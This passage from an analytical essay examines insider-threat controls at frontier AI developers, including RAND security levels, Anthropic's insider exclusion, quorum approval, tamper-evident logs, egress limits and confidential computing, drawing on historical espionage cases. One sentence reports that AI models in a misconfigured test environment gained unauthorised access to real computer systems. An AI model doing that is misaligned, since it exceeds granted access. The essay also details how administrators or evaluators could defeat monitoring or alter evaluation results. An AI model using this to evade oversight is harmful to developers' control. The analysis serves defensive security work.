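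RAND's five security levels don't include malicious insiders until the third, so the first two (SL1 and SL2) in effect assume that staff with access are honest. The last column of the table combines RAND's recommended measures with inferences about staff based on the attackers each level is meant to stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer should usually stop | Meaning for insiders |
|---|---|---|
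| SL1 | Amateurs | The developer trusts its staff, but logs which account opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | The developer removes permissions people no longer need, and nobody can edit the sensitive logs |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious employees | Any employee might be a thief, so others review sensitive actions and approve copies of the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | An employee might be working for a state; hardware protects the monitoring logs |
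| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A state might spend years recruiting or placing an employee |

A mole is both an insider and part of a state's operation, so SL3 can sound more reassuring than it is. Ames and Montes both had help from foreign intelligence services. Such a service could give an AI developer's employee software written to defeat a particular control, or expert advice on which controls to avoid. Stopping that employee would require SL4 or SL5, even if he had the same job and permissions as a thief acting alone.

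By that measure, developers are not ready for moles. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, a little higher than Thiergart's estimate a year earlier. Both estimates are informed judgements, not audit results.

The levels also don't cover all of a developer's secrets. A company could follow all of RAND's recommendations for weights and still leave its chip designs and source code where hundreds of engineers could copy them. Ding stole secrets of this kind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies list their training data and algorithms alongside their internal models, and consider extra protection for those too.

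### Controls at Google and xAI

American law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Google and xAI, or prosecutors in Google's case, described the companies' precautions to show that they had met this requirement. The descriptions are probably accurate but incomplete, since their writers had no reason to dwell on weaknesses.

According to the indictment, Google limited the files Ding stole to employees whose work required them, logged certain transfers out of its network, and used both software and human analysts to look for suspicious patterns. On paper, these precautions cover much of what RAND recommends against insiders. They failed because Ding had a legitimate need for the files, and because the monitoring missed a year of uploads that he had taken simple steps to disguise.

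xAI listed background checks, training, a dedicated security team and encryption on employees' devices. It also cited two outside standards. One is NIST 800-171, the American government's rules for protecting sensitive but unclassified information on contractors' systems. The other is SOC 2 Type II, a report by an independent auditor on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. These standards can show that a company has controls and uses them, but they don't grade the controls against a particular attacker, as RAND's levels do. A company can pass such an audit without anyone having asked whether it could stop one of its first twenty engineers.

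### Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders

The ASL-3 Security Standard in Anthropic's policy calls for strong protection against most attempts to steal model weights. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, counted the company's own employees among the attackers covered. But it excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning staff who could get access to the systems that process the weights, such as engineers who worked with the weights every day.

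The exclusion has a reasonable defence. Anthropic adopted the standard for models that might give dangerous help to people with few resources. An Anthropic employee argued online that the main danger from such models came from individual terrorists and small groups, and that a company could contain it by keeping out most opportunistic attackers. A small terrorist group is unlikely to have a member among Anthropic's engineers. It is also very difficult to stop someone whose job is to handle the weights, and acknowledging this in the policy is more useful than promising protection the company cannot deliver.

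This defence is weaker for thieves who work for a government or a competitor. They would look first for people with access to the weights, whom the standard leaves out. The defence also depends on how capable the models are. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may now rival some of the most sophisticated and well-resourced attackers at hacking, so a foreign intelligence service has much more reason to recruit an engineer than it did in May 2025.

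The forum post accusing Anthropic of falling short of its own policy focused mainly on a different group, the people who run the cloud providers' data centres. The writer argued that if managers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft counted as sophisticated insiders because they could get to the machines, the exclusion covered perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had taken it to mean 50 to 100. If they did not count, the standard required Anthropic to be well protected against them, and he doubted that it was.

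The Anthropic employee replied that he took sophisticated insiders to mean people with authorised access to the weights, few of whom worked for the providers, although he wasn't sure why the policy used the wider phrase. He believed that Anthropic was well protected against data centre staff without that authorisation, but said he wasn't familiar with every detail of the partners' controls. He said the company would still treat a theft by an excluded person as a security incident.

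The argument then turned to whether someone with physical access to the machines could extract the weights. Another participant pointed to Nitro, the system that runs Amazon's cloud computing. Amazon designed it so that no Amazon employee can read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group examined it and found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand physical attacks, which he took as a sign that existing ones could not. An expert team could test this by trying to extract weights from the kind of machine that runs Anthropic's models. Without such a test, the critic has the stronger argument about the wording, but whether someone could get the weights out remains an open question.

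In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a policy built around regular risk reports and its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The first risk report described some controls that would hinder engineers as well as outsiders. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, one control allows only approved programs to run, as RAND recommends at SL4. Another limits outgoing data but falls short of SL4 because Anthropic enforces it through the network instead of hardware. Anthropic's precautions against sophisticated insiders may therefore be better than its earlier promise suggested, but a promise would give outsiders a standard to hold it to.

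### Untested models and altered results

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, requires additional safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical" ability in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, or that OpenAI expects to reach it. This applies even if only OpenAI's own staff use the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomes this because developers' policies seldom say that internal models may need more security than public ones. But it finds OpenAI vague about which measures would apply and when.

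The essay also points out that a company may never test some of its internal models. Evaluators use versions without safeguards, and developers train some models to misbehave so that researchers can study them. A small team might use such a version without anyone checking whether it had crossed a threshold. Evaluation staff and safety researchers work with these versions more than most people do, so some of the staff who handle the most dangerous models could be working under weaker security than the company would require if it had tested those models. The essay recommends that companies automatically assess every internal model, and protect any that pose more risk than the best public model against attackers at RAND's fourth level or above.

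A larger gap is that RAND's levels and Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard both measure security by whether an attacker can steal the weights. An employee who changed an evaluation result or deleted part of a log without copying anything would not defeat the goal of either. Some of the measures would still make this harder, especially RAND's rule that nobody can edit the sensitive logs. But a log of who opened a file would not show that a test had been too easy.

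Anthropic's roadmap goes beyond theft to sabotage and manipulation of models, but only as a future aim. Manipulating a model also differs from manipulating the evidence about it. OpenAI uses that kind of evidence to decide how much security a model gets, so someone who kept a model off the list for testing could weaken its protection without falsifying a result or touching the weights.

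## Which controls still bind the people who run them?

A developer's controls are mostly settings, lists and programs that someone at the company has to be able to change. The engineer who sets the limit on outgoing data may also read the alerts when traffic exceeds it. The limit then stops researchers and outside hackers, but it restrains the engineer only if every change to it requires another person's agreement or leaves a record that the engineer cannot access.

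Quorum approval and logs held by another party do the most against a disloyal administrator. Expiring access does little, and encrypted hardware mainly leaves fewer people with the power. All of these controls work better against theft than against dishonest judgement, such as an evaluator knowingly reporting that a dangerous model is safe.

### Fewer people with access

A developer can shorten the list of people who can reach the weights by first working out what access each job needs. RAND noted that most work with model weights does not require unrestricted read access to them. A researcher who wants to question a model, for example, can often use an interface that returns the model's answers but not its weights. The developer then withdraws direct access from everyone the interface serves, and repeats the exercise when people change jobs. In February 2026 Anthropic considered a pilot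 in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through such interfaces. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of its security and safety targets, lists the pilot as a candidate project. In April the company chose two other projects.

Nevo's calculation shows how much a shorter list reduces the risk when any one person can act alone. This example uses an illustrative rate of one disloyal person in 1,000 instead of his 2%, and still assumes that each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. The chance that a group of n people includes at least one disloyal member is then 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 4.9% for 50 people and 63% for 1,000.

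The people who run the interface and maintain the list are still on the list and can add names to it, so this control binds only the people it removes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the ideas behind a model into compartments so that fewer people know the whole of a valuable technique, with stricter divisions as the expected attacker gets stronger. An engineer who knows one part can betray only that part. But compartments do less to restrict the person who puts the parts together or the person who decides who belongs in which compartment.

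### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can both complete and conceal it. When a developer copies a model to a new data centre, for example, one engineer can request the copy, a manager from another team can approve it, and an automated service can make it. Someone from a third team can then check the list of copies against the approved requests.

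In this arrangement, a disloyal engineer can make a false request, but the reviewer may see that the destination is wrong. A disloyal reviewer can ignore a suspicious copy but cannot create one. The arrangement holds up well against a single disloyal administrator as long as the roles are separate in practice. But people cover for each other during holidays and night shifts, and at a small company one person may hold two of the roles. A manager with authority over both teams can also undo the separation without touching any software.

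The setting that turned off both filters and logs for Anthropic's contractors shows how easily a developer can combine two duties by accident. Anthropic could reconstruct some of what had happened only because it had kept many of the conversations. According to rud.is, the company used another model to search them, which flagged 62 that were not part of authorised testing, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse in those.

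Evaluations are harder to divide between groups, because comparing two lists of copies is a clerical job, while judging whether a test was difficult enough takes expertise that only the people who wrote it may have. Even if one group writes a test, another runs it, and a third decides what the result means for release, the other groups may still take the writers' word that the test was difficult enough. Ames's proposal to review all of the CIA's Soviet cases would have put him in a position similar to the test writers'.

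### Quorum approval

Quorum approval requires at least m of n named people to consent to an action, and the two-person rule is its simplest case. For example, an engineer asks to open the model weights and gives a reason. The system sends the request to the people on a fixed list, who log in with their own credentials and agree or refuse. It opens the weights only when enough of them have agreed, and it records their names.

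At the same illustrative rate of one disloyal person per 1,000, the chance that a group of n people includes at least two disloyal people is 1 − 0.999^n − n × 0.001 × 0.999^(n−1). The table compares this with the chances of at least one and at least three.

| Disloyal people needed | Group of 50 | Group of 100 | Group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Two | 0.12% | 0.46% | 26% |
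| Three | 0.002% | 0.015% | 8% |

Requiring two people to act together cuts the risk about fortyfold in a group of 50, but only by a little more than half in a group of 1,000, so a quorum doesn't remove the need for a short list of authorized people. The benefit also depends on the assumed rate of disloyalty. At Nevo's rate of 2%, a group of 50 has a 26% chance of containing at least two disloyal people, the same as a group of 1,000 at the rate assumed here, because the expected number of disloyal people is one in both cases.

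These figures could be too high, because two disloyal people may not know about each other. A thief working for a competitor and a mole working for a foreign service would each see the other as an honest colleague who might report them.

These figures could also be far too low, because they assume that people turn disloyal independently. A foreign intelligence service that knows about a two-person rule will look for two people, and its first recruit can tell it who is on the list and who is short of money. Spies have often recruited others. Marta Velazquez introduced Montes to Cuban intelligence, and the navy radioman John Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son. If people turned disloyal independently, a group of 50 with one disloyal member would have about a 2.4% chance of having another. If a foreign service could get a second recruit one time in ten, the chance of a disloyal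 pair would be 0.49%, four times the figure in the table. If it succeeded half the time, the chance would be 2.4%, half the risk without any rule.

An honest but careless colleague has the same effect as a second recruit. If approvers grant one unjustified request in ten, one disloyal person has a 10% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, and the combined figure for a group of 50 is again 0.49%. I suspect carelessness is the larger problem at most companies, since approvers may see dozens of reasonable requests for every bad one.

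The person who administers the approval system may be able to add a name to the list or reduce the number of approvals. A sensible rule is to require at least the same quorum for any such change as for the action itself. Cryptography can remove these settings altogether. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret, such as a file's decryption key, into n shares so that any m of them rebuild it and fewer than m reveal nothing.

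For a quorum of two, secret sharing uses a straight line. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person holds one point on the line. A line through a single point could cross the axis at any height, so one person learns nothing about the key, but any two people can combine their points to find it. A quorum of three uses a parabola instead. There is no list that an administrator could edit to lower the threshold. But whoever runs the computer that combines the points could take the key, so this step needs protected hardware or witnesses.

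### The NSA and the internet's root key

The best-known two-person rule for system administrators followed a leak by an administrator. Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large number of secret documents in 2013. That June the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress the NSA was working on such a rule. In August he said the agency would also cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90%, mostly by automating their work.

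At the illustrative rate, cutting 1,000 administrators to 100 would reduce the chance of at least one disloyal person from 63% to 9.5%. With a two-person rule, the relevant figure would be the chance of at least two, which is 0.46%. The NSA fell short on both measures. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2016 that the agency had introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, but that staff did not consistently lock the server racks inside. The agency had also not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking secret material home for about twenty years and whom the new rules had not stopped.

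A stricter quorum protects the internet's root key. Computers use the domain name system to turn a name into a numerical address, and digital signatures let them check that the answer is genuine. Those signatures form a chain that ends in a single key, which the non-profit ICANN keeps inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven trusted volunteers from the internet community, and the device works only if at least three of them take part. Volunteers have met about four times a year since 2010 to sign the next set of keys, and ICANN broadcasts the ceremony.

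The volunteers cannot use the key alone, because ICANN staff control the building and the safes, and different staff open different safes. The staff normally cannot use the device without the volunteers. The volunteers are also much more independent of each other than two colleagues on one security team. They come from different countries and employers, so no single manager can instruct three of them, and a foreign service would find it harder to recruit several at once.

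In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a ceremony for several days because a safe lock failed and a locksmith had to open the safe. Two months later, the pandemic stopped most volunteers from travelling, so a quorum could not meet. Some volunteers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who ran the ceremony and signed enough material for nine months instead of three. For that one ceremony, the staff held powers that the design was meant to keep apart, though the volunteers watched remotely.

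An AI developer could copy much of this for rare actions, such as changing who may approve access, but not for routine work with the weights, which may involve dozens of people a day.

### Access that expires

With expiring access, nobody has a standing right to open the weights. Engineers request access when a task requires it, and their permission lapses automatically after a set time. In 2025, Anthropic combined this with approval by a second person. If 50 people each need the weights for four hours a week, about one of them has live access at any given moment, so a random employee's stolen credentials will usually not open the weights.

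A disloyal engineer gains access the same way as a loyal one, by asking for it when there is work to do. Anthropic's policy therefore counts anyone who can request access as a sophisticated insider. Making access expire does help with people whose jobs have changed. Hanssen read thousands of case files from a liaison post that gave him no need to see them, and he might have lost that access years earlier if he had needed to justify renewing it. Ames did lose access when he changed jobs, and he complained about it. The person who runs the expiry system could still extend their own access unless a second person has to approve the extension.

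### Logs that an administrator cannot quietly rewrite

An administrator who can edit an audit log can remove evidence from it. A hash chain makes such edits visible by using a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same number.

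The system calculates a fingerprint for the first entry in the log. For the second entry, it takes the text together with the first fingerprint and calculates a new one, and it continues in this way:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry before it. If an administrator alters entry 4,000 of a 10,000-entry log to remove his name, the stored fingerprint for that entry no longer matches its text. If he replaces that fingerprint too, the one for entry 4,001 is wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

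He could recalculate all 6,001 fingerprints from there onwards in a fraction of a second. So a hash chain offers little protection unless someone else has a copy of a recent fingerprint. If an outside auditor receives the latest one every hour, the administrator can still rewrite the log, but its fingerprints will no longer match the auditor's, which he cannot change. If he stops sending fingerprints, the auditor will notice.

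Entries written since the last hourly fingerprint can still be changed. The auditor can tell that someone altered the log, but can't recover the original entries without keeping a copy. Most importantly, the chain does not prevent an administrator from copying the weights and taking them, though it will keep a permanent record of the copying.

The hash chain also preserves false entries. When an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google, the log would have recorded that Ding was in the building, and hashing could not have revealed the error. Even a perfect log is useless if nobody reads it, as happened with the FBI's logs of Hanssen's searches.

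Anthropic has started working to review more of its logs. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development activities and using AI to analyse them for worrying behaviour by insiders and other security threats. This would reduce the company's dependence on the few people who have time to read logs. It would also give whoever configures the analysis a say in what counts as worrying, so the company should not let the same person administer the systems under review.

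### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can limit outgoing data by keeping the weights in an environment with few exits, measuring what leaves, and blocking or slowing traffic above a set rate. At one gigabyte a day, a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, to copy out.

By then the copy would be worth less. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, an outsider could train an equally good model after 1,000 days with about a seventeenth of the computing power. The thief might do better with a compressed copy of 63 gigabytes, which would take about nine weeks to steal at the same rate. That still leaves far more time to notice than an overnight theft would.

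All this depends on the limit not being changed. If one administrator can raise it to 100 gigabytes a day, the theft takes ten days instead of 1,000, and if he can lift it entirely for an approved transfer, the theft may take a few hours. Infrastructure staff sometimes need such transfers, so a developer should require a quorum to approve any increase, restrict the higher rate to one destination, and make it expire automatically.

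Cloud providers generally charge for data that leaves their systems, so they keep their own count, which a developer's administrators cannot edit. Comparing that count with the developer's own would reveal a limit on outgoing data that an administrator had raised without telling anyone, but only if the person making the comparison does not report to that administrator.

A limit of one gigabyte a day is also impossible for some systems. RAND pointed out that customers expect frontier models to be online at all times, which makes the models hard to isolate. A billion tokens of answers are about four gigabytes of text, so a popular service would exceed the limit almost immediately. The limit is more realistic for research systems and storage, which don't have to send answers to millions of people.

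### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use

When a computer runs a model in the ordinary way, its administrator may be able to read the decrypted weights from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the processor.

When the machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The machine sends the signed fingerprint to a separate service that holds the key that decrypts the weights. The service releases that key only if the fingerprint matches one on its list of approved software. The processor then decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model there and sends out only the answers.

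The people who maintain the servers, including the cloud provider's administrators, can switch a machine off or delete files, but they can't read the weights. This constrains a large group, but not the people who approve the software, whom Nevo warned about, or those who run the key service. Developers can require a quorum for both jobs and let outsiders check the approved software before it runs. Developers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

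Anthropic's candidate projects in February 2026 also included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development, but this was not one of the two projects it began in April. For one of those two, which deals with a related problem, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers came from a particular set of weights, and began signing all text that its models exchange with users and programs inside the company. By October the signatures had caught one very rare and harmless fault. The technique could make it harder for an evaluator or an intruder to swap in a different model during a test, but it could not show that the test questions were too easy.

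### What AI developers say they have deployed

In its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic called two-party control necessary to secure advanced AI systems. It announced such a system for its model weights almost two years later, in 2025. In a 2024 post about its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party and that these permissions expired.

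In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten notable controls for its weights. Four mainly check the identity of the person logging in: physical security keys, approved devices, hourly re-authentication for powerful accounts, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. These help against an outsider with a stolen password, but a disloyal engineer already has the key and the device and works in an approved location.

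The other six, which could hinder an insider, are limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, a list of permitted programs, barriers between networks, central monitoring, and a rule against writing weights to storage outside the secured area. How far each binds an administrator depends on who can change it, which Anthropic has not made public. The company withheld part of its description of second-person approval for safety reasons, and its August report, according to rud.is, restated the ten controls with caveats on six of them blacked out. It did not identify which six. There are good reasons not to publish the gaps in a security system, but without that information outsiders cannot tell whether the controls apply to the people who run them.

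Some of Anthropic's published measures address this directly. For the code that contains weights and security systems, Anthropic requires extra review of some changes, a digital signature on every change, and a named team responsible for the most important files. An engineer who wanted to weaken a control by changing its code would have to get past a reviewer and would leave a signature. Anthropic also requires its cloud partners to have their own audit logs and approval rules.

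Even so, Anthropic does not claim to be safe from these people. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Nine months later, it said in its risk report that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had made so far. It has since set a target of completing most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

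### Costs in speed, emergencies and evaluations

A two-person rule can take more staff time than people expect. If 50 people each make two requests a day and an approver spends ten minutes on each, the approvals take almost 17 hours of work a day, or about two full-time jobs. If approvers spend one minute on each instead, the total falls to less than two hours, but much of the protection may be lost too. Anthropic said that its stricter rules for changing code had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because it uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes. It gave no measurements, and a company has an interest in saying that its security rules don't slow work down.

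Isolation is more burdensome. In May 2026 Anthropic said that, after initial discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to put some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. It has not given figures for the lost productivity. In 2025 Thiergart questioned whether a developer could serve models to customers at all under the strictest of RAND's security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that basic measures to protect the knowledge behind the models would impose little burden, but the strictest ones could include limits on researchers' travel and communication.

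A quorum can also fail in an emergency because too few approvers are reachable. Suppose that seven people can approve an action and that each is independently reachable 80% of the time. A rule that needs two of them will fail about 0.04% of the time, one that needs three about 0.5%, one that needs five 15%, and one that needs all seven 79%. A large quorum also makes it easier for a few disloyal members to stop the company from acting. If five of the seven must approve, three can block an action by refusing.

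Many organisations let one person act alone in an emergency, with an immediate alert to everyone else and a review afterwards. In effect, the alert and review replace advance approval by others, and a disloyal administrator could be the person who declares the emergency. A developer can limit the damage by letting one person act alone only to cut off access, shut down a transfer or disconnect a machine, where a mistake usually causes only a delay. Opening access or raising a limit can still require two people.

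Evaluators often need conditions that security rules try to prevent, such as models without safeguards and sometimes internet access to test realistic attacks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a badly configured outside test environment let its models gain unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations for several weeks while it worked on the problem. Such a pause is sensible, but while it lasts the company has less evidence about what its models can do.

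Showing the test questions to only a few evaluators makes a leak less likely, but it also means hardly anyone else can judge whether the test was hard enough. A second team can catch a dishonest evaluator only if it sees the same questions, so each person the developer adds to check the evaluators could also leak the test.

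## Who can vet and investigate the security team?

Quorum approval and outside copies of the logs limit what a disloyal administrator can do alone. A developer still has to decide whom to trust to approve requests, and somebody has to investigate when a log looks wrong. Both jobs usually belong to the security team, which is a problem when the person being vetted or investigated works there.

The CIA and the FBI struggled for years to vet and investigate their own security staff, although they had powers over employees that no private company has. They missed or excused warning signs during vetting, and neither was good at searching its own ranks without help. AI developers have recently promised more outside scrutiny, but most of it seems likely to concern their models more than their staff.

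### What an agency can demand

American intelligence agencies can reinvestigate employees every few years, require financial disclosures and polygraph tests, and withdraw access from anyone who refuses. The FBI made little use of these powers before it caught Hanssen. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) reports that by 2006 about 10,000 FBI employees had to file financial disclosure forms, and that the bureau hoped to cover all 19,000 with access to its most closely held intelligence by 2008. The number of people subject to regular and random polygraph tests rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005. But the FBI gave only 4,721 security polygraphs in fiscal years 2002 to 2005, too few for most of those people to have taken one.

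Wider coverage left less time for each person. From December 2004 the government required reinvestigators to interview an employee's references and neighbours only if something else raised a concern. The FBI adopted the change to reduce its backlog. The security officers who interviewed employees and their colleagues still had only the questionnaire the employee had filled in, which had been one of the weaknesses in Hanssen's 1996 reinvestigation.

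When the CIA's Office of Security looked into Ames's money in December 1990, it checked only his account at one credit union. Officials in that office later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they had not known they could legally ask other institutions.

The polygraph gave the CIA false reassurance. In April 1991 an examiner asked Ames whether he was hiding contacts with foreigners, and his responses indicated deception. After several hours the examiner stopped and asked him to return. Four days later a different examiner passed him. The first examiner had not seen the results of the background investigation, and wrote in the file that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". The pass nevertheless made the mole-hunters less suspicious, and that autumn they put the inquiry into Ames on hold.

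Leandro Aragoncillo also passed the FBI's test for applicants in April 2004. He was a former Marine who had already given secret documents to Philippine politicians while working in the Vice President's office. He denied ever disclosing classified information, and the examiner found no sign of deception. That summer he became an FBI analyst in New Jersey and began taking documents from the bureau's case system.

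### What a company can demand

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from requiring or requesting a lie-detector test. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or an act of industrial espionage, may still ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect them. The employee can refuse, and the employer cannot dismiss them based on the result or the refusal alone. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, forbids private employers from making a test a condition of employment.

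A developer therefore cannot copy the FBI's random tests, even for the handful of people who run its logs. The act's exemption for security firms covers only job applicants at companies whose main business is supplying guards, armoured cars or alarm systems. If a developer does secret work for the Defense Department, the government may test the staff on that contract for counterintelligence purposes, but not the developer's other staff.

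Companies can repeat background checks during employment, but federal law requires them to get the employee's written permission and to provide a copy of the report before acting on it. California restricts employers' use of credit reports but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, so a developer there could probably check the credit of staff who handle its weights. The developer would not have a power like the one the CIA used in 1992 to get Ames's records from banks and credit card companies. It could ask staff to declare their finances, though employees' large share sales would make unexplained wealth hard to spot.

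Discrimination law also limits how a developer can vet its staff. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people differently because of their national origin, and immigration law forbids most discrimination by citizenship status against citizens, refugees and many permanent residents. Both make exceptions for requirements the government imposes, such as a security clearance for a particular job. These exceptions would not cover a developer that decided on its own to keep people born in China away from its model weights.

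Employers have much more freedom to watch what people do on company systems. They can also require everyone in a sensitive job to report second jobs, approaches from foreign officials and the use of work devices abroad. If Google had known about Ding's post at Rongshu, it would have had good reason to act, whatever his nationality. Rules about conduct are easier for a private company to defend in court, and they more directly address what it wants to prevent.

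### Five spies among 5,000 staff

Even an agency with every legal power would struggle to find spies by testing people, because spies are so rare. Suppose an organisation has 5,000 staff, five of them spies, and a check that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of loyal people.

| | Spies | Loyal staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 250 | 254 |
| Cleared | 1 | 4,745 | 4,746 |
| Total | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

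The check flags 254 people, including four of the five spies, so about 98% of those it flags are loyal.

One spy per 1,000 staff is also a pessimistic assumption. At the crude 1985 rate of one known spy per 120,000 clearances, the same check would flag about 7,500 loyal people for each spy it caught. If its mistakes were random, repeating the check annually for five years would flag nearly 23% of loyal staff at least once.

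Raising the threshold for failing a test clears more loyal staff but also lets more spies pass. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published a review of polygraph research with a similar example of 10,000 employees and ten spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail nearly 1,600 loyal people. A threshold that cut the false alarms to about 40 would catch only two spies. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it to screen employees.

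A second, different check does better. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would leave about three of the four spies and 12 or 13 of the 250 loyal people under suspicion, so one in five suspects would be a spy. Independence is hard to achieve, because an examiner who knows that Ames passed the last test is more inclined to pass him again.

Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 staff work in security and one of them is a spy. The check would flag about 12 loyal members of the team and have a one in five chance of missing the spy. Somebody would then have to investigate a dozen people who know how investigations work, some of whom might normally run them. Taking them all off sensitive work for a few months would leave the team about 5% short, which a developer could manage once but probably not every year.

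None of this accounts for deterrence, which may be the better reason to test people. Hanssen and Ames both suggested that stronger checks might have deterred them. After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random polygraphs, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because of a well-founded fear of false positives. They continued to trust employees without adding other checks, such as financial disclosure or regular reviews of computer searches, which would have posed a greater risk to Hanssen than to his colleagues.

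### False suspicion

In the search that ended with Hanssen, the FBI accused the wrong man. Its main suspect was a CIA officer, later named as Brian Kelley, who had worked in counterintelligence and helped uncover the evidence against Felix Bloch. Despite an extensive investigation, the FBI found no conclusive evidence against him. It still sent the Department of Justice a 70-page report that presented him as a significant KGB mole, although several senior FBI managers doubted this. The CIA put him on leave for about a year and a half, and agents told members of his family that he was a spy. He escaped prosecution because the FBI identified Hanssen while prosecutors were still reading the report.

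Kelley's position made him look guiltier. He knew about the cases the mole had betrayed and how investigators worked, so agents could take the lack of evidence against him as a sign that he was good at hiding it. Anyone on a developer's security team who came under suspicion would face the same problem.

An accuser inside the security function can do even more harm. James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974 and spent much of the 1960s looking for a Soviet mole he never found. His search damaged the careers of several loyal officers, and in 1980 Congress passed a law allowing the CIA to compensate people it had wronged. One of Angleton's staff eventually argued that Angleton was the mole. There is no good evidence that he was, but a real mole in his post could have done much the same damage by accusing the agency's best people.

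Screening by national origin casts suspicion on a whole group and leaves most of the problem unsolved. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 staff were born in one rival country and that three of the five spies are among them. That group would spy at six times the rate of their colleagues, but 997 of them would be loyal, and the other two spies would be among the staff nobody was checking. A foreign service that noticed the policy would recruit from the unscreened staff. Ames, Hanssen and Montes had no family origins in the countries they spied for.

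Suspecting staff because of their national origin would be especially harmful for AI developers. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Investigators who start from origin can also make serious mistakes. The US government held Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, in solitary confinement for about nine months in 1999 and 2000. He pleaded guilty to one of the 59 charges, mishandling restricted data, and the judge apologised for his treatment.

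The Aragoncillo case is better evidence that foreign ties can matter. He was born in the Philippines and told the court that he had acted out of loyalty to it. He also had two siblings who were not American citizens, which under the rules should have barred him from the most closely held intelligence, but a specialist approved his access anyway. An agency with a clear rule about foreign ties should apply it. But the record of his computer searches is what exposed him, and those searches would have looked just as strange if he had been born in the United States.

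### An agency that looked elsewhere

The FBI investigates spying in all American agencies, including itself, and for two decades it was much more willing to suspect the others. Its 1986 task force could not tell who in the bureau had known about Motorin and Martynov, so it investigated nobody. In September 1987 the task force reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, but without a list of people to check, it was very unlikely to find any.

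Two further studies did no better. The first reviewed old allegations of spies in the FBI in date order. By late 1988 it had covered only the 1950s and 1960s, and the bureau dropped it the next summer, before it reached the recent losses. The journalist David Wise reported in *Spy* (2002) that Hanssen supervised the analysts working on a study of this kind. If so, Hanssen, who was responsible for the losses, had a say in how the bureau looked for their source.

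The other study examined more than 50 operations that had failed since 1986 and suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely cause. Hanssen had betrayed most of the significant ones. The joint CIA and FBI unit's 1993 report listed 40 CIA employees who had had access to the lost cases but included no comparable list for the FBI. The Justice Department's Inspector General found that the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search for the mole who proved to be Hanssen.

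Loyalty to colleagues probably explains part of this, but the way the FBI worked also mattered. Managers deferred to the investigating squad even when they doubted its conclusions. The bureau did not mention weaknesses in its evidence to the Department of Justice, whose lawyers were supposed to judge the case. It also kept information about spies outside the CIA, such as the FBI agent Earl Pitts, from the CIA officers helping with the hunt, who might otherwise have asked why nobody was looking at the FBI.

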